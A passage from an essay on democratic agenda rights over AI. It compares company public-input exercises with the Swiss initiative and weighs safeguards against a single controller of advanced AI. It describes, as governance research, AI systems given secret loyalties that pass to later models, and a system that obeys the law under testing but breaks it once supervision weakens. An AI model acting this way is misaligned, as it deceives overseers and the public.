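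The researcher sometimes understood the participants better than the automated method did. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. But one person cannot work through responses from millions of people.

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and set aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. The company also warned that public input was less likely to change rules with higher authority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

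OpenAI had a good reason not to follow the rankings mechanically. Someone judging a single political message may not consider what would happen if a model wrote millions of them, each tailored to its reader. But a company can nearly always point to a risk that participants did not see, and here OpenAI alone decided whether that risk was serious enough to overrule them. It could have explained the risk to the same participants and asked them to rank the answers again.

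### Meta's forums and Anthropic's interviews

In October 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a forum on how AI chatbots should behave. At a second forum in 2024, they asked people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents.

The forums followed a method called deliberative polling. Participants answer a survey, read arguments for and against a set of proposals, discuss them online in small groups, and ask experts questions. They then answer the survey again, so the organizers can see how informed discussion changes participants' views. After the first forum, majorities found it acceptable for a chatbot to use a person's past conversations or seem human, provided users know about it.

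People in these forums could reason together, which neither Polis nor OpenAI's rankings allowed, and they chose their questions for the experts. But the organizers wrote the proposals beforehand and participants could only rate them, so little merging was necessary. The results were advisory, and it is hard to trace a particular change in a Meta model to them.

Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, makes this criticism of deliberative polls in general. Reber values the polls and works with the Stanford researcher who developed them, but regards them as interactive surveys that give citizens no chance to write proposals together. Joint writing is harder to organize and would make before-and-after comparisons less exact, since people would end up judging options that did not exist at the start.

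A much larger exercise came from Anthropic in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they used AI, what they hoped it could make possible and what they feared it might do. They came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Participants could raise any concern in their answers, but they did not propose rules or vote on one another's ideas. Anthropic set the questions and interpreted the answers. The team that carries out such research says its findings feed into changes to Claude's behaviour, but it does not promise to adopt any particular one.

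This exercise included only people who already used Claude and accepted an invitation, and it described their hopes and fears instead of producing a text that the company could accept or reject. Having more participants therefore does not make it more democratic than the exercise with 1,002 people.

### Grading and extending the public's power

Several proposals aim to clarify how much power a public input exercise hands over. In 2024 Aviv Ovadya and colleagues published a framework called *democracy levels*, which grades decisions from 0 to 5. At level 0, an authority decides alone. Just above that, it consults the public but still makes the decision. At higher levels, a public process makes decisions that bind the authority, and near the top it also chooses its own questions and procedures. By this standard, the company exercises were consultations, even when participants wrote many of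 the options.

A grade of this kind can stop a company from presenting a survey as a transfer of power, but only if each decision gets its own grade. A company could let the public make binding choices about a chatbot's tone, and earn a high grade there, while it alone decided which models to build and whom to sell them to. Huang and colleagues warn that their method does not cover a company's organizational and governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting from the need for public input on those.

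Another proposal is citizens' assemblies on AI, with members drawn by lot. Belgium tried a temporary one in 2024, when 60 residents spent three weekends discussing AI in Europe. A standing assembly could follow up on earlier recommendations, as East Belgium's Council does, and choose its own topics if its rules allowed. If a government or a group of companies funded it, no single company could shut it down after an unwelcome answer.

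Critics doubt that any such body can represent everyone an AI system affects. A random sample of 1,000 people can measure an opinion to within about three percentage points, so excluding people is a bigger problem than small samples. The exercises so far have left out people who did not follow news about AI, did not read English or did not use Claude. A global lottery could include more of them, though it would still face hundreds of languages and governments that punish open speech.

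Expertise is a second difficulty. It is hard to foresee how a rule will affect millions of conversations, and the company usually has the best evidence. Assemblies can give people time and independent advice, but Bagg's worry about whoever briefs the members applies here too. A company's experts may know better than anyone how a model will respond to a rule, but this does not tell them whether free speech should outweigh protection from insult.

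Reber has a more basic complaint about many AI-based platforms for public participation. He calls them an engineers' democracy that offers "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". He would limit language models to tasks such as translation, summaries and moderation, and would want agreement first on the democratic principles that the tools must meet. OpenAI's exercise went well beyond those tasks, since a model judged what the company's rules required and proposed changes to them.

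Even an honest company can prefer questions whose answers will cost it little money, and none of these exercises asked people whether the company should delay a profitable model. Askell and colleagues admit that Anthropic's commercial incentive might affect which traits it encourages in Claude. They also write that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. In the Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, a writer with four years on the board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, applies a similar lesson from social media, where companies always consider their profits.

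### Which points of control moved

The table compares three exercises with the Swiss initiative at the five points where an authority can hold agenda power.

| Point of control | Anthropic's public constitution | OpenAI in 2025 | Meta's forums | Swiss initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making proposals | Participants and researchers | Company | Organizers | Citizens' committee |
| Support needed | Cut-off chosen by researchers | No fixed level | No fixed level | 100,000 signatures, fixed by law |
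| Admissibility test | Researchers | Company | Organizers | Parliament, on three grounds |
| Wording | Participants, edited by researchers | Company | Organizers | Citizens' committee |
| Carrying out the result | Company | Company | Company | Parliament |

Only Anthropic's exercise clearly gave participants part of the right to propose, and with it some control over the wording. Even there, they could act only when the company invited them, and only on the subject it had chosen. A Swiss initiative committee can start when it likes and pick a subject the government would rather avoid. An equivalent right at an AI company would let outsiders put a rule to a vote without waiting for a consultation.

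The other exercises mainly gave the companies information. That can change decisions, but the companies, unlike Swiss politicians, faced no threat of a ballot. The European Citizens' Initiative is a closer comparison because the Commission also makes the final decision itself. OpenAI published its data and explained why it had not adopted some proposals, much as the Commission must explain a refusal. But OpenAI did so voluntarily, and a petition signed by a million people would not oblige it to answer again.

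In 2009 Meta, then called Facebook, gave its users a stronger right. It promised to hold a vote if more than 7,000 users commented on a proposed change to its terms. The result would be binding if more than 30% of active users voted. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. A binding result would have needed roughly 300 million voters, so Facebook treated the vote as advisory and ended the system.

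## Could shared agenda rights bind whoever controls advanced AI?

Facebook could end its users' votes at little cost, because most users went on using the site anyway. Whether a controller of advanced AI could drop a shared agenda right as easily depends mostly on how much it needs other people. The answer differs between three situations:

- *Rivals under law*: several companies or states have comparable AI systems, and courts and elected governments can still make companies obey.
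- *A dominant but dependent controller*: one company, state or small group is far ahead, but still needs soldiers, engineers, suppliers or allies to cooperate.
- *A self-sufficient controller*: AI systems do everything the controller needs, including policing and defence, and obey only the controller, so no strike or boycott can hurt it.

### From several rivals to one controller

The world of late 2026 is closest to the case of rivals under law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they have not released. People can already use ordinary agenda rights to propose rules for these companies, and the companies can use the same rights. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) discusses OpenAI's entry into California's initiative process. The company filed a measure on children's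 use of chatbots after an advocacy group had filed its own, and the two sides agreed on a joint text in January 2026.

A company's lead may not last. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* (2026), a forum post, predicted that competitors and eventually open models would catch up, and that a smaller group could then cause serious political disruption. Anthropic itself released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards against misuse.

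Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how a lead could still turn into sole control. Even dictators need people to fight, administer and produce, and those people can refuse. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. They could also secretly build this loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public, and have those systems build it into later ones. Or a few executives or officials could keep exclusive access to the best systems for weapons design, strategy and hacking.

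Whoever controls advanced AI would probably still depend on other people for a long time. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that AI helps autocrats monitor people, but that they still rely on henchmen who can shirk, defect or disobey. Outsiders may find it hard to tell when this dependence ends. If secret loyalties were widespread in AI systems, a country could appear to have competing companies and independent officials while one person already controlled the systems they all relied on.

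### Reasons to agree on a right early

An agenda right can make an exclusion public. In the vote on the building site, a petition could have shown how many voters preferred plan A to the winner, and whoever left plan A off the ballot would have had to justify that choice.

That number could matter a great deal to a controller who depends on others. Suppose a dominant company needs its 100 engineers, and 60 of them object to the company's list of admissible values. Each objector would stop work if at least 40 colleagues did the same, but expects only 20 to, so nobody stops. If they can all see that 60 have signed a petition, they can stop together.

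The number of signatures can also help whoever controls the AI. If only ten engineers sign, the company learns that it can safely go ahead. Signing in public would expose the objectors to reprisals, so the total should be public and the names secret, which is hard to arrange when the employer runs the computers.

A fixed rule also leaves the controller less discretion. If every outlook supported by 1% of people gets a place on the list, the controller has no grounds for removing its rivals one by one. The controller can still break the rule, but others can recognize a broken rule more easily than a biased judgement.

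The best time to agree on such a rule is before anyone knows who will lead. Forethought makes this argument for safeguards against coups in general, on the grounds that leaders who might end up on the losing side have good reason to support them. How strong that reason is depends on what the leaders want.

Suppose five leaders each have a one in five chance of gaining control. They can let the winner devote all future resources to his or her own outlook, or they can agree now to give each of their five outlooks a fifth. If a leader's satisfaction grows with the square root of the resources, the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 to her and a guaranteed fifth is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, so she should sign the agreement. A leader who values every extra unit equally rates both options at 0.20, so he will prefer the gamble if he thinks his chances are better than one in five, and several leaders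 may think that at once.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different values could share the future, gives reasons to expect leaders of both kinds. Extra wealth does less to satisfy most personal wants as people get richer, but someone might want as many galaxies as possible for their own sake, or want to fill them with happy beings. The essay suggests that each side might give up very little by sharing. In one example, people with ordinary moral views get the Milky Way and a group that wants to maximize total wellbeing gets all the other reachable galaxies, which gives each side a future close to the best it could hope for. But if both sides want the same resources for rival gods, they have less to trade.

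A controller that is unsure of its values has a further reason to keep the list open. The essay points out that if only a few people hold power, the correct moral view, if there is one, is less likely to be represented among them. If none of them holds that view, trade among them cannot advance it.

### When the controller says no

None of these arguments can force a self-sufficient controller to comply. A petition signed by billions would show the controller that they disagreed, but it would not need any of them. According to Forethought's report on coups, strikes and civil disobedience might lose their force once AI systems can replace the strikers, and a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards the report recommends. Officials in Florida and Utah weakened agenda rights even though courts and voters could challenge them, and this controller would not face courts or voters.

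One reply is to build the restraint into the AI systems. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents able to do computer-based work as competently as human experts be designed to obey human laws. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier essay, defines such a system as one that follows the law as a person would have to, whether or not its owner wants it to. If the law gave every outlook with 1% support a place on the list, and the owner told the system to leave one out, the system would refuse, like a soldier or official who rejects an unlawful order. The controller would again need someone's consent.

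AI systems that obey the law could protect a shared agenda right only if the law contains that right and clearly ranks above the systems' owner. In one scenario from Forethought's report, a company trains AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, so they could help insert secret loyalties into the next generation of systems if no law forbade it. In another, military robots must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first. A controller who could get the legislature to repeal the agenda right would not have to break the law, so the systems would also have to check that any repeal had followed the proper procedure.

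Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds precedents for giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, since some legal systems already treat certain groups this way. She is more doubtful about the proposal's technical side, because a system might obey the law during testing and break it once supervision weakens. O'Keefe and colleagues call their own account a first step that leaves many important questions unanswered.

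O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed otherwise, before giving the agents public power. Forethought recommends that auditors search the models, training data and training code for hidden loyalties. The auditors would also have to confirm that the systems in use are the ones they examined. A government can order a company to let auditors in, and a controller that depends on allies may admit auditors to reassure them. A self-sufficient controller can keep auditors out, so only restraints already built into its AI systems could still bind it.

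### Vetoes held by several parties

Another way to keep a controller dependent is to split up the power to act. Suppose the AI systems will not carry out any permanent allocation of resources unless seven of nine independent keyholders approve. The keyholders might be courts, foreign governments, rival companies and citizens drawn by lot. If the controller has a 30% chance of capturing each one, and capturing one doesn't make the others easier to capture, its chance of capturing at least seven is about 0.4%.

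The rule also limits obstruction. If each keyholder has a 10% chance of trying to block a good decision for selfish reasons, three or more will do so about 5% of the time. If a single keyholder could block a decision, good decisions would be blocked 61% of the time.

The 0.4% figure assumes that the nine keyholders are independent. If they all rely on one AI adviser supplied by the controller, and a biased adviser would sway them all, the controller needs to succeed only once and its chance returns to 30%. Forethought similarly advises governments to buy military AI from several providers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

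Someone with a veto can block a decision but can't add an excluded outlook to the list. If the controller's own list stays in force after a veto, the veto protects the controller. To prevent this, a veto would have to mean that nobody makes the permanent decision yet. Keyholders could also sell their approval, or divide the future among themselves as members with vetoes divided the prize in the bargaining models. They should therefore be able to enforce the rule for the list but not choose what goes on it.

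### Who counts, merges and advises

A controller can also accept an agenda right publicly but defeat it in the way it runs the process. If the controller's AI systems count signatures, decide which proposals are duplicates and help people write new ones, the controller can shape the agenda without openly excluding anyone.

Government agencies already have a reason to hand the analysis of public comments over to AI. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in July 2026 that AI-generated comments made it harder for the tax agency, the IRS, to identify duplicates, and that the IRS had no policy for mass or AI-assisted comments. One proposed rule had drawn more than 44,000 comments. According to CFO Brew, IRS officials are considering AI tools to help analyse comments.

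Even an honest administrator could lose minority views this way. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had 18 language models summarize them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order in which a model received the opinions also affected the result. The researchers scored the summaries with a small model trained on human ratings. Its scores are a rough measure, since they correlated at about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. General-purpose language models did worse as judges, which is a reason not to rely on one to check another.

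*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours a large role for AI in public discussion, but acknowledges this problem and asks for human oversight. Outsiders could check a list of options against published, anonymous signatures, and rival groups could each run their own software to find duplicates. Proposals could stay separate unless their signers agreed to merge them. But none of these checks can recover a proposal that the system persuaded someone not to make.

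AI writing assistants could have that effect on a large scale. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving their meaning. All the models shifted the opinions in the posts in a particular direction on at least some topics. One of Google's small open models moved posts toward approval on every topic except atheism, where it moved them toward disapproval. Such a bias could change which outlooks people proposed for the list.

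Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when many people read and answer one another through such a system. In a simplified version, opinions run from 0 to 1 and everyone starts at 0.5. People give a weight of 20% to their starting view and 80% to what they hear, and the AI moves every message a tenth of the way toward 0.8. The first messages shift from 0.50 to 0.53. The average opinion x stops moving when

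x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08),

which gives about 0.59. The total shift is nearly three times as large as the change to the first message, and no single edit would look suspicious.

This is a model, so it can't show how far real opinion would move. But the researchers found evidence that operators can control the direction in which it moves. They tested the instructions for a feature on the social network X in which the model Grok explains a post. Grok supplied supporting context more often for posts against abortion than for posts in favour of abortion rights, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions. Outsiders could find that guideline because X had published the instructions. A choice of assistants from competing suppliers would give people some protection, but less if the models share the same biases, as those in this study largely did.

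### Invented signers

Outsiders can also corrupt the count, whoever runs it. In 2023 the British government asked the public about restrictions on disposable vapes and received 118,756 responses. The health department classified 90,835 (76%) as coming from bots. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), about four in five of the genuine respondents supported the restrictions, and nearly all the flagged responses opposed them. Assuming all the genuine respondents answered that question, counting the flagged responses would have cut apparent support from about 80% to about 19%.

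The department left out the flagged responses, and the ban went ahead. It is still unclear who sent them. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that the study's authors could not check the department's classification. The flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, and all but two answered exactly three questions. That uniformity must have made them easier to spot, and a simple script could have produced them. A language model could now write a different explanation for each invented citizen.

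In the next case, from June 2025, the air quality agency for much of Southern California voted seven to five to reject fees on new gas heaters and furnaces. It had received more than 20,000 messages against the plan, under real names, through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-assisted advocacy letters. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the agency usually gets fewer than half a dozen comments on an item. Planning Magazine reports that staff contacted about 175 of the senders. Only five replied, and three of them said they had not written to the agency.

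Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 messages were false, and it is unclear how the campaign used AI. The messages may not have decided the vote, since almost 40 local governments opposed the plan and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. But the episode suggests that people's names can appear on messages without their knowledge. The agency is considering a system to verify that senders are human.

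AI has so far done less to increase genuine support. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026), a political scientist who studies direct democracy, expects AI to make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting laws, organizing campaigns and tailoring messages to each voter. He proposes watermarks on AI-generated content, independent audits and AI platforms run in the public interest.

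The petition site Change.org offers a test of part of this prediction. In October 2023 it gave all users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI drafting tool, eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared trends in these countries using data on 1.5 million petitions. The tool made a typical petition about 54 words (49%) longer and made petitions more alike. Independent raters judged the writing better. Yet people did not write more petitions, and petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures or attract a comment.

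So better drafting alone did not win supporters, perhaps because readers were choosing among texts that had become more polished and more alike. We can learn little from the study about personal persuasion by newer systems, and nothing about forged signatures. If an agenda right had large consequences, people would also have far more reason to cheat than they do on an ordinary petition site.

### Proving that a signer is one person

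In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed *personhood credentials*, which let someone prove online that they are a real person without revealing who they are. A petition could use them as follows:

1. An issuer checks that an applicant is a person who has no credential yet, and gives her one.
2. When she signs a petition, her device uses the credential to produce a code for that petition.
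3. The organizer checks that the code comes from a valid credential and has not appeared before.
4. For another petition her device produces a different code, so nobody can link the two signatures.

*Clear Human Web* (2026) describes a related system based on the European Union's digital identity wallet, an official app for identity documents. A website could confirm that a visitor is human without learning who she is or whether she has visited before. But the system can't limit how many identities each person uses on a site until wallets restrict pseudonyms. That gap matters more for a petition than for an ordinary website, because one verified person could sign many times.

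Credentials would make forgery on the British scale much harder, but they would also give agenda power to the issuer. A controller who issued them could invent citizens or refuse credentials to opponents. Outsiders could compare the number of credentials with the census, which would expose a million invented people but not a few thousand in a large country. Having several issuers would reduce dependence on any one of them, but they would have to check one another's lists for people who had applied twice, which would put privacy at risk.

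A credential does not show that its holder wrote the petition, understood it or signed freely. Campaigns could pay people to sign, and an AI system could persuade them one at a time. The only complete answer to paid signatures would be to stop counting signatures. An agenda council drawn by lot needs no signatures, and bots cannot volunteer for it if members have to attend in person. But whoever controls the AI could then concentrate on persuading the council's few dozen members.

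### Values that would end toleration

If a list is open to everyone, a movement might use its place on it to win influence and then forbid every other outlook. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1945 that unlimited tolerance would lead to the disappearance of tolerance. He opposed suppressing intolerant ideas as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, but claimed the right to suppress them if their followers answered arguments with force.

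Popper's distinction suggests a narrower test than "too abhorrent to consider". The rule could limit what a winner may do instead of what a participant may believe. A religious group that thinks all other faiths are false could still have a place, as long as no result allowed it to remove the others from the next list. This would protect the others much less if a decision were permanent, because there may be no next list. The rule would then also have to guarantee every listed outlook a share that no winner could ever take away.

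A test of conduct would also cover threats. Forethought's essay on compromise describes a person who does not care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates, especially if suffering counts more heavily than happiness. A group could lose its place for making such threats, whatever it believes. Threats can be hard to define, though, since a union that promises to strike is also threatening to make someone worse off.

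Whatever the test, someone has to apply it.

| Who applies the test | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The controller | Can act quickly on inside knowledge | Judges its own rivals |
| A court | Must apply a written text and give reasons | The controller may choose the judges or ignore them |
| A majority of voters | The controller cannot appoint it | May exclude an unpopular minority |
| A body drawn by lot | Members have no career to protect | Depends on whoever briefs it |

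Even an honest controller is the worst choice to decide whom to include, because excluding others leaves more room for its own outlook. A majority has the same conflict of interest. Forethought's essay warns that a majority could ban things it does not especially value but a minority values highly, as Swiss voters did with minarets.

A body drawn by lot can use a stricter voting rule with little downside. Such a rule would protect an outlook that divides the country, but not one that nearly everyone dislikes. Suppose a body of 101 citizens needs a two-thirds vote, or 68 members, to exclude an outlook. If 55% of the public want to exclude it, a referendum will do so, but the random body has less than a 1% chance of doing so, unless discussion changes its members' minds. If 75% of the public want to exclude it, the body will almost certainly agree.

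The best protection for a despised minority is a text that defines the grounds for exclusion and a court that follows it. The text has to be narrow, or the court gains much of the discretion that the rule was meant to take from the controller. It should also prevent participants from changing those grounds through the same procedure, as the Swiss People's Party tried to do with its deportation initiative.

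The rule could also require a court and a body drawn by lot to agree before anyone loses a place. If each would wrongly exclude a harmless outlook 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will do so only 1% of the time. Requiring agreement also makes it harder to exclude dangerous outlooks. If each would exclude 80% of those on its own, they would agree to exclude only 64%. That trade-off is reasonable where a place on the list only gives an outlook the chance to seek support, but not where it brings immediate control over resources or weapons. In that case, the rule should make exclusion easier.

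### Those who cannot sign

Even a fair petition process leaves out those who cannot petition. According to Forethought's essay, many groups of people won better treatment by persuading, protesting and striking, but chickens cannot organize, and humans slaughter some 200 million of them a day. Wild animals cannot petition either, and far fewer people know anything about their lives.

If the law gave animals a trustee, that trustee would also have to choose between theories of what is good for them. One trustee might want to leave wild animals alone, and another might want to reduce the suffering that predators and parasites cause. A single reserved place would hide that dispute, but two trustees with opposed views could each put an option forward.

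If any AI systems have experiences that matter morally, they might be able to sign petitions, but a company could run a million copies of one system and collect a million signatures. Personhood credentials prevent this by excluding all AI systems, including any with a real claim to take part. What an AI system says may also be poor evidence of its interests. Forethought points out that designers could create digital minds that never complain and even enjoy a servitude that might still be bad for them. Such minds might need someone other than their owner to speak for them, using evidence beyond the minds' own statements.

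People who do not yet exist cannot object to any decision, including one that prevents them from ever existing. Some views in population ethics, the study of how to value futures with different numbers of people, hold that creating more happy lives is good in itself, while others hold that nobody loses if those lives never begin. A trustee for future people would have to take a side on this question or speak only for those who will exist whatever is decided.

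People born later could speak for themselves if the decision were still open. A rule could make large allocations temporary, or set aside some resources for later generations to divide. Neither option needs a trustee, but both would leave the resources meant for later generations within reach of whoever controlled the AI systems in the meantime.
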